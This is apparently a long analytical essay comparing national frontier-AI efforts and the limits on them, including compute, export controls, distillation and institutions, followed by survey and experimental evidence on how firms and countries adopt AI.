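India divided its support among many projects. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI program, chose 20 proposals for new models and approved subsidized computing for 237 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Those projects share 9.3 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 1,060 chips running for a year, or fewer than five chips per project on average.

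That total apparently leaves out the largest grant, the government's 2025 promise to Sarvam of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training of V3, not counting earlier experiments. If the chips arrived on time, Sarvam had enough computing power to train a much larger model than the two it built, which have 30 and 105 billion parameters. Its goals may therefore explain the size of its models better than its chip supply does. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a strategy of adapting AI to India and helping customers use it.

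Money is also a limit. Sarvam raised $345 million in 2026, 87% of all funding for Indian-language AI start-ups (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about three days.

Europe has a strong research base, and its main problem seems to be building large clusters. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023. Two years later it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 chips. Its team presumably has much of the necessary know-how, though it has less practice with very large runs than its American rivals.

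The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with €20 billion for sites of about 100,000 chips each. It has since enlarged the plan, but the sites were still at the planning stage in late 2026. xAI reported building its first cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days. Musk could make the decisions for xAI himself, while the Commission has to agree on rules, sites and shares of the cost with member states and private investors.

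A finished gigafactory would still need a developer able to use it. If the Commission divided each site among hundreds of companies and universities, Europe could have plenty of chips but no cluster large enough for a frontier training run. That might still be the right choice for European industry.

### What held the programs back

Compute is the most obvious limit in South Korea and Europe. Changing mandates also delayed South Korea, while India and Saudi Arabia mostly pursued goals other than frontier AI. Talent shortages are harder to see from outside. Motif and MBZUAI evidently found enough skilled people to build a top-ten model, but perhaps not enough to run a cluster a hundred times larger.

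None of the five countries has given a single model team resources close to those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Their programs therefore can't show whether a national lab with such resources would fail for lack of organizational capacity, as the nuclear comparison suggests. Saddam Hussein's nuclear program failed despite having more money than many successful ones.

Motif 3, from a start-up in a democracy, and K2 Horizon, from a state university in a monarchy, reached the same score within weeks of each other, which counts against the strongest version of the capacity argument. Teams in quite different political systems can evidently build a model that would have led the world not long before, at least if they can learn from published models.

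However, the tie between South Korea and the UAE can't separate the effects of money and institutions, because the countries differ in both. More money in Abu Dhabi could have made up for weaker institutions, or the two teams could have had similar resources and skills. Five countries are also too few to separate at least five possible causes.

South Korea's new project will be a better test, because many of the same engineers will probably have about ten times as many chips under the same ministry. If they come close to China's best open models, compute was probably the binding limit, but if they barely improve on Motif 3's position, something else was. The government is also replacing a contest with a single pooled effort, which could affect the result too. The project still won't have an American lab's resources. Even if each new chip does the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 the government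 plans to buy would equal only a sixth of what xAI used at the end of 2025.

### Four ways to organize a national effort

A state laboratory can keep a team together for years without answering to investors, which helps if know-how comes from practice, but outsiders may never test its work. MBZUAI avoids this problem by publishing its models with their training data and code, as The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports. Artificial Analysis rated one of its models, K2 Horizon, on the day of its release. A government that worries about wasting money on a weak laboratory could require the same openness, although competitors could then copy the methods.

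A subsidized competition lets a government compare several teams before choosing one, which in theory suits officials who can't judge the technology themselves. Motif entered late and built the best model, and a ministry choosing one company at the start would probably have picked a more famous one. But the comparison only helps if the ministry then backs the winner. Ryu admitted that elimination had also stigmatized the losing companies, which may make the best companies reluctant to enter.

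Splitting the chips between teams probably set South Korea back only modestly. Pooling the three remaining teams' chips would have given one team three times as many. According to the regression, that would raise a score of 50% to about 59%, a useful gain but far from enough to reach the frontier. Pooling the teams' best engineers might have helped more, or it might have created the same kind of rivalries Google faced when it merged its two labs.

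Backing a national champion concentrates money and leaves daily decisions to a company. This limits political interference, and customers provide some of the outside checking that state labs lack. But the company's interests can diverge from the government's. Sarvam received subsidized chips to build Indian models, but now also plans to run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese models, for its customers. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the government's policy more than the company, because they think India backed a few champions without building the industry around them.

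Governments can try to keep some control over AI companies by owning shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the Indian government will get 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its support. Such a small stake gives the public a share of any profits but hardly any say in what the company builds.

Buying access to foreign models is the quickest way to get good AI. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects that once a frontier-level model is available, Korean companies and agencies will prefer it to the national foundation model, even if both are Korean. The same reasoning applies to foreign models, which are already available.

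This creates a problem for governments that also fund domestic developers. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the Korean government to become the first customer of domestic AI companies, because many have good technology but no sales record. That would give them revenue and feedback, but public employees would have to use weaker tools in the meantime.

A foreign supplier can also raise its prices or cut off access, and its government can order it to do so. Downloading an open-weight model removes most of this risk, because nobody can take back a copy that runs on a country's own servers. But the model will fall behind the frontier, and the country will depend on a foreign developer to release a newer one.

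## China and Russia: regime type and restricted chips

China is the only country besides the United States whose developers regularly come close to the frontier. It is an autocracy, and since 2022 American export controls have limited which chips its companies can buy. Russia is also an autocracy, has even fewer chips, and is much further behind. Comparing the two can help separate the effects of regime type, organizational capacity and resources. The export controls are especially useful for this because they reduce a developer's resources but leave its engineers and managers in place.

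### How far China is behind

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the test and the date. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It seems to have shrunk since. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average 4 months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

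The Chinese start-up Moonshot announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model matched an American one on one index after 93 days. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reports that it initially passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6 Astra second seven weeks earlier.

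Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model a score of 55. After Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the score fell to 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 has since extended the American lead to 18 or 19 points.

Even on a fixed test, the estimated gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how it is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores jump from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Counting from the nearest weaker American model overstates the gap, while counting from the nearest stronger one understates it. An analyst can also fit smooth lines to both countries' results.

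The gap also grows by one month each month between releases. In July 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, just above OpenAI's o4-mini from April, so it was a little over three months behind. Moonshot's best model that November scored 145.1, which put it almost seven months behind o4-mini.

Cyber tests usually show larger gaps than general ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two leading Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But in July 2026 Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, scored only 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind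 and falling further behind*, a forum thread about an earlier American evaluation, suggests that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks, but also notes a less charitable explanation, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

Chinese labs probably trail the frontier by three to eight months as of late 2026. They got this close with surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its November 2025 model with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 120 times as many. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot may have trained on answers from other developers' models, whose compute isn't included in its figure. Even so, the number of operations in the final training run clearly doesn't determine how well a model scores.

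### Three Chinese labs and what limits them

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could therefore start in 2023 without outside investors. In interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang described a lab with little hierarchy, where researchers can use the cluster without approval and recruit colleagues to work on an idea. One researcher's personal interest led to a method that greatly reduces the memory a model needs. Most of the staff came from Chinese universities, and Liang wanted them to produce original work instead of copying American labs. The lab had resources, autonomy and probably some national pride, which is close to what Hymans recommends.

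Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But he also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training, and that less efficient use of data doubled this to four times as much. More chips would offset that disadvantage but not remove it.

Alibaba, which owns the Qwen team, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Lin Junyang, then the team's technical lead, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. He thought a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. Lin left in March, reportedly during a reorganization.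 His departure evidently didn't stop the work, since by July Alibaba was previewing a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Yang Zhilin, a former Carnegie Mellon doctoral student, founded the start-up Moonshot in 2023, and Alibaba is one of its main investors. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Moonshot trains its models on computing capacity it rents abroad, so it depends on foreign data centers more than some rivals do.

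A hedge fund's offshoot, a division of an internet giant and a start-up have all built models near the frontier, which suggests that no single form of ownership is essential. Their leaders mostly blame the remaining gap on a lack of chips. They may well be right, but they have an incentive to say this because they want more chips, and blaming US export controls lets them avoid admitting to any bad management.

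### Export controls as a test

If chips are the binding limit in China, cutting the supply should slow Chinese labs even though their people and ways of working stay the same. The United States has cut the supply several times, though it has also partly restored it.

| Date | American policy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips |
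| October 2023 | Bans those versions too | Nvidia designs the H20, which is much weaker for training |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and more chipmaking tools | Chinese companies draw on stockpiles |
| April 2025 | Requires licenses for the H20, then allows sales again in July | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Announces sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers | Chinese officials at first hold up imports |
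| November 19, 2026 | Requires licenses for data centers abroad that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power | Moonshot looks for capacity in Europe and for Chinese chips |

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, measures how long each leading open model took to match a closed one on the Intelligence Index. The gap was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months for the best open models of mid-2026. Chinese labs therefore narrowed the gap while the chip controls were in force, which seems at first to contradict the resource explanation.

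However, the early controls had gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips, but they might have overtaken American labs. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese labs to use chips more efficiently, in which case having fewer resources improved their organization, and the effects of resources and organization are harder to separate.

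Chinese policy also makes the test harder to interpret. When Chinese officials discourage companies from buying chips that Washington allows, they add to the shortage, so US export controls are not its only cause.

#### The rule of November 2026

The latest rule could make the answer clearer, because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next big model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot's rival Z.AI has already switched on part of its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

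A longer wait between releases would put Moonshot further behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Suppose every model comes out three months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the gap grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With a release every twelve months, it grows to fifteen and averages nine. Other Chinese labs could fill part of this gap with their own releases. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

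The resource explanation can also predict how long a given loss of compute should delay a lab. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a lab that loses half its compute needs between four and five months of progress to make up for it, and a lab that loses three-quarters needs about nine months.

The resource explanation would gain support if Moonshot slowed down by roughly this much while Z.AI slowed down less, and if Moonshot recovered after finding chips elsewhere. If Moonshot verifiably lost most of its compute and still kept its pace for two major releases, the explanation would be wrong about Moonshot, and the company's ability to use chips well would matter more than how many it has. If both companies slow down equally, the cause is probably something they share. Z.AI is an imperfect comparison because the new rule could also delay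 its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and Chinese chips may bring problems of their own.

#### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Analysts first need to know how many chips the restrictions kept from Chinese labs. In a report on chip smuggling for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to establish precisely how much compute Chinese developers had.

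Renting chips abroad was a legal way around the controls. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia, according to The Business Times. The new rule shows signs of having an effect. Asian data centers have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. But prices can fall for other reasons, and a Chinese company may be able to conceal its role by renting through an intermediary.

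Distillation causes a different problem because it gives a lab some of the benefit of compute that another company paid for. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Both companies have since made their models harder to copy. Constantin writes that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have done the same.

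This crackdown began shortly before the new chip rule, so both could have caused the same delays. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to one person quoted in The Business Times. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model is also late. Blaming the chip rule for all of these delays would overestimate its effect.

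The delays also suggest that Chinese labs have been getting more help from American models than one would guess from their scores. Distilled answers are a resource, like any other training data, but a lab needs considerable skill to turn them into a good model. If Chinese labs fall well behind without them, part of what looked like organizational capacity came from American models. So far Z.AI has responded by getting more performance from a smaller model. It says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion.

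### Russia

Russia's two main developers are Sber, a bank in which the state owns just over half the shares, and Yandex, a private internet company. Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion rubles ($17 billion) in 2024, but it can't easily spend that on chips because Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Yandex's largest known supercomputer at the time had about 1,600 A100 chips, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek's parent fund had. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics chips were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

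Independent tests of Russian models are rare, so any estimate of the gap is rough. In November 2025 Sber released a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token. Its design closely follows that of DeepSeek V3, which is almost the same size and came out eleven months earlier. If Sber's model was about as good as V3, and V3 was almost ten months behind the best closed models, Russia was more than a year and a half behind them. Yandex built one of its main 2025 models on top of an open-weight model from Alibaba.

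GigaChat Ultra also counts against the strongest version of the capacity argument. A state-controlled bank in Russia, where one man dominates politics, organized and completed a large training run, though it had a published Chinese design to follow.

Russia has lost IT workers as well as access to chips. Its digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country that year. He said 80% of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad, which limited the loss, at least at first. But remote work is less useful for secret projects or sanctioned banks.

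Yandex is an unusually good case for separating the effects of people from those of resources, because it split in two. Its co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned in 2022 when the European Union sanctioned him, and later condemned the war in Ukraine as "barbaric". In 2024 the company's Dutch parent sold the Russian business for about $5 billion, kept some foreign operations and about 1,300 employees, and renamed itself Nebius. With access to Western capital and Nvidia's chips, Nebius soon won contracts worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft and Meta with computing power.

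Engineers from the same company therefore did very well once they could buy chips. This supports the resource explanation for Russia, but not conclusively. The engineers who left may have been better than those who stayed, and Nebius rents out clusters, which is easier than building frontier models. Leaving Russia also freed them from its government, so access to chips wasn't the only thing that changed.

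### Whether private companies protect their researchers

Unlike Saddam's nuclear scientists, Chinese AI companies have outside investors and customers, many of them foreign, to judge their work. The government doesn't have to choose the best technical approach, because several companies try different ones and it can see which works. If officials ruin one company, others continue. Private firms may therefore protect researchers from a ruler's interference better than a state laboratory could, and they reduce the ruler's dependence on flattering reports.

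This protection has limits. In November 2020, days after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, the government stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in 2021 and then punished ride-hailing, tutoring and gaming companies. Over the next two years, Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

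Alibaba's success in AI suggests that political interference does not always ruin technical work. The company released its first Qwen models in 2023 and within two years was one of the world's leading open-weight developers. But the crackdown was a weak test, because it was mainly about finance, data and market power, and officials did not tell engineers how to build models. It was also ending when the race to build chatbots began. Its worst effects may be hard to see, since they include companies that nobody founded because investors were afraid.

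A later case fits Hymans's theory better, because officials influenced a technical decision and the work suffered. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. However, the authorities wanted Chinese chips largely because American controls had made foreign supplies unreliable, so the chip shortage helped cause the interference.

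Yandex had less protection than the Chinese firms. During the war it sold its news service and home page to VK, a company with close ties to the state, because news had become too politically dangerous. A private owner can evidently protect researchers only as long as the ruler doesn't care much about what the company does.

### Autocratic demand for AI

Autocracies may even help some AI companies by buying technology that keeps the government in power. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy*, using data on facial recognition companies, government contracts and protests in China. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. The technology also seemed to reduce protests. When the weather made protests more likely, places that had already bought more facial recognition had fewer of them than elsewhere.

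The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. An earlier paper by Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, suggests that access to government data was one reason. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later developed more commercial software than those whose contracts came with little data.

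These results contradict the idea that autocracy is always bad for innovation. They are less relevant to frontier language models, which learn mostly from text and code. Surveillance video is little help in training these models, and a chatbot that answers political questions freely is a problem for a censor. The papers also count software products, and a company can release many products without being near the frontier. They compare companies within China, so they don't show whether the same companies would have done better or worse in a democracy.

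### Two readings of China

One reading is that China's institutions are strong enough for frontier AI even though the country is an autocracy. It has excellent universities and a capable bureaucracy, and officials have mostly let companies choose their own methods, much as General Nie shielded the bomb scientists. On this view, Hymans's distinction between legal-rational and neo-patrimonial states still matters, but China is closer to the legal-rational type than its political system suggests. Russia, where power is more personal and institutions are weaker, does worse, which fits this reading.

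The other reading is that regime type has little influence on AI. China has the world's second-largest economy, huge numbers of engineers and many competing companies, which could be enough under almost any government that leaves the companies alone. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates built equally good models under very different systems. In late 2026, the difference between Anthropic and Meta, which are under the same government, was larger than many differences between countries.

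Russia's case doesn't show which of these readings is right, because Russia has both weaker institutions and far fewer resources than China, with an economy less than an eighth the size. The first reading is also hard to test if analysts call a state's institutions strong whenever its AI companies do well. Xi Jinping has concentrated more power in his own hands since 2018, when China abolished presidential term limits, and China's AI companies improved enormously over the same period. Anyone who considers personal rule a serious handicap has to explain this improvement, perhaps by arguing that the damage takes longer to appear.

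Future Chinese policy could show which reading is right. If Beijing starts to merge labs, allocate chips between them or dictate which hardware they train on, the first reading implies that they will fall further behind than the loss of chips alone would explain. The second implies no extra delay unless officials stop the companies from competing. The case of DeepSeek and Huawei slightly favors the first reading, but it is weak evidence because it involves a single delay, which DeepSeek could end by going back to Nvidia. The Chinese case already rules out any forecast that excludes a country from the frontier simply because it is an autocracy.

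## Surveys and studies of who puts AI to use

Far more states and firms can use frontier AI than can build it. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs about $20 a month in the United States and slightly more in Europe, and anyone can download an open-weight model for free. When almost everyone can get the technology, differences in use should depend less on money and more on skills, needs and organization.

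### Horowitz on military innovations

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his 2010 book, to adopt an innovation a state must have the money to buy or build the technology and be able to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

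Horowitz judges the financial demands of an innovation by the cost per unit, such as a single ship, and by whether the technology also has civilian uses, which tend to make it cheaper. He judges whether an organization can change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on research and experiments, and how old it is. A navy that defines its task as sailing battleships will find aircraft carriers harder to accept than one that defines its task as controlling the sea.

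Rich states have an advantage in adopting expensive innovations that fit existing routines. When an innovation is inexpensive but disrupts those routines, newer and more flexible organizations are favored. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, but a group has to recruit, train and justify its attackers in a new way. Horowitz found that older groups were less likely to adopt it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never did, while Hamas began using it within six years of its founding.

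Age is a crude indicator of a group's flexibility, though. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argue that size is a better indicator. The IRA may also have expected to lose supporters if it used suicide attacks, whatever its age or size.

AI costs little per user, but how much an organization must change depends on the use. An officer can draft a letter with a chatbot without asking anyone. If AI plans an army's supply deliveries, people lose some of their authority and need new training, and someone has to check the plans. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that simple uses will spread quickly almost everywhere, while uses that change how an organization works will spread slowly.

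### Ding on general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies how technology changes the balance between great powers. He argues that long-run growth depends more on how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in many industries (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). This differs from the common view that a country pulls ahead by dominating the newest industries first.

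The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* describes one of Ding's examples. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses used computers more widely, because the country had many more software engineers and computer scientists. Ding argues that a large supply of ordinary engineers mattered more than a lead in the most advanced products.

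Japan's stagnation in the 1990s also followed the collapse of a huge property and stock market bubble, so its example is less clear than it looks. Ding's argument is about change over decades, so a few years of data on AI can't confirm or refute it.

In a 2024 EIG interview, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding described China as still a "fast follower" in AI. He thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. Chinese models have come closer to the frontier since then, but in Ding's view that matters less than how many Chinese factories, hospitals and offices use them well.

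### What share of firms use AI

Estimates of how many American firms use AI range from 7% to 78%, mostly because researchers ask different questions of different people. The main official source is a Census Bureau survey of businesses, conducted every two weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it has since asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Much of the rise in reported AI use in late 2025 therefore probably came from the new wording.

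Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed answers to the new question from about 117,000 businesses. Only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted responded. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a European survey that lists eight kinds of AI to project how American firms would have responded to the same list. They also discuss a survey of senior executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which seems to overrepresent large firms.

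| Estimate for the United States | Date | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, for producing goods or services | Early 2025 | 7% |
| Census Bureau, for any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Bick and colleagues' projection from the European survey | Early 2025 | 34% |
| Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, weighted by employment | Published in 2026 | 78% |

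Most of this use is limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and rarely production or distribution. Two-thirds use it only to help with existing tasks. According to Yotzov and colleagues, most executives use AI for less than two hours a week, and over 80% report no effect on productivity. This is roughly what Horowitz's theory predicts for a cheap technology whose more valuable uses require reorganization.

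Large firms use AI more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the six months to early May. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) reports, from the bureau's figures, that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

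Part of this difference arises because a firm counts as a user if any of its departments uses AI, and larger firms have more departments. If each department had a one in ten chance of using AI, a firm with one department would count as a user 10% of the time, and a firm with ten departments 65% of the time. Surveying workers instead of firms avoids this problem. Bick and colleagues found that 53% of Americans in workplaces with more than 250 employees use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26% in workplaces with fewer than ten, so large employers do seem to be ahead.

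Large firms' higher use of AI is the opposite of what one would expect if large organizations are rigid, as Horowitz's critics assume, and AI requires a lot of change. But large firms can afford specialists, and they employ more office workers, whose tasks suit current AI. Even the firms that find AI hardest to absorb may count as users as soon as one team has a subscription.

Returns are rising more slowly than use. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* describes a survey in which 44% of respondents said their organizations used AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The share who said AI brought their organizations a large benefit, including at least 5% of operating profit, stayed at about 6%.

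### Well-managed firms

Economists have a standard measure of management, which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen introduced in 2007. Interviewers scored 732 manufacturing firms in four countries on 18 practices, such as whether managers track performance, set clear targets and promote people on merit. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable. Because the measure doesn't depend on whether a firm uses AI, it is a much better test of the role of organization than a lab's benchmark scores are.

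Britain has the most useful data of this kind. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) used a similar method in a survey it sent to about 55,000 businesses, which asked about AI for the first time. Only 2% of the worst-managed tenth of firms used AI in 2023, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth. These figures alone don't prove that better management caused the difference, because well-managed firms also tend to be larger, richer and more skilled.

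In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the management scores of 1,292 British firms in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1, with whether those firms used AI in 2023. Because the scores came first, it is less likely that AI use raised them, though some firms may already have been using AI in 2020. After accounting for size, industry, age, region and productivity, they found that firms that scored 0.1 higher were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to use AI.

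The effect is modest. A difference of one standard deviation in management scores (0.16) corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points in AI use, and about a third of the firms in the sample used AI. Management and all the other factors together explained only about 2% of the variation in which firms used it, although such figures are often low for yes-or-no outcomes.

The sample may hide some of the effect. Coyle and colleagues included only firms that used AI or thought it applied to their business but hadn't tried it. This left out half of the larger group they drew from, which had said that AI did not apply to them, and a good manager may be more likely to notice that it does.

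Coyle and colleagues also found that management scores did not predict the use of robots or specialized software. They take this as evidence that the result does not just reflect generally better firms, which would presumably adopt every technology sooner. The argument is weaker for software because 70% of the firms already used it, leaving less for management to explain. Robots were about as rare as AI, but a firm's need for them depends heavily on what it makes.

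Tracking performance and setting targets predicted AI use better than training and promotion practices did. Among firms with several sites, those that let local sites decide on new products were 5.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. This resembles Hymans's claim that experts need control over their own work, while the results on tracking fit Braut-Hegghammer's emphasis on oversight. A well-run firm may combine local autonomy and oversight, because managers who can see how decisions turn out can leave them to staff.

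Workers' own reports show a stronger relationship. In early 2026, Bick and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries, asking among other things whether their employers reward performance, promote on merit and deal with poor performers. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher among workers who rated their employers one standard deviation better, and Bick and colleagues still found a relationship after accounting for country, occupation and similar differences. But the same workers reported both their AI use and their employers' practices, and ambitious employees might be more likely both to use AI and to think well of employers who reward performance.

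Encouragement from employers may explain much of why American workers use AI more than European workers do. Differences in education, age, occupation, industry and firm size account for just over half of the gap, which averages about 11 percentage points. When Bick and colleagues added whether employers encourage AI use, the factors together accounted for nearly all of it. Providing AI tools was also associated with more use, but providing training was not. Some employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it, so encouragement might have a much smaller effect than it appears to.

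### Experiments and gradual rollouts

A random or gradual rollout can show what AI does once people have it, because those who get it early are similar to those who get it later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. New agents gained roughly twice as much and the most experienced gained little, apparently because the assistant passed on the best agents' tacit knowledge. But a study of one company can't show whether better-run companies gain more.

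In a study of more than 7,000 workers at 66 large firms, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues chose at random who got Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of their tasks. People can answer email faster on their own, but having fewer meetings requires their colleagues to change too, and giving licenses to scattered individuals doesn't bring that about.

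An experiment in Kenya comes closer to testing whether good managers get more from the same AI. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser they could message on their phones. The adviser had no effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems. The results suggest that equal access can widen the gap between strong and weak firms, although past performance is not the same as good management.

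Years before ChatGPT, Bloom and colleagues tested the role of management by giving months of free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of 17 Indian textile firms. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year. The plants also used computers more, because their new practices required them to collect and analyze data. This supports the idea that better management leads firms to use more technology, though a computer that stores production records is much simpler to use than a system that makes recommendations and is sometimes wrong.

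### Countries

The broadest country data come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15–64 who use generative AI. For the second quarter of 2026, the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported that Microsoft put this share at 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, and France was close to 50%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the United States moved up from 24th place during the first quarter.

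The surveys of workers contradict this ranking. Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in the European countries they surveyed. France was among the lowest of these countries. Americans were also ahead in using AI outside work, so Microsoft's inclusion of private use doesn't explain the conflict.

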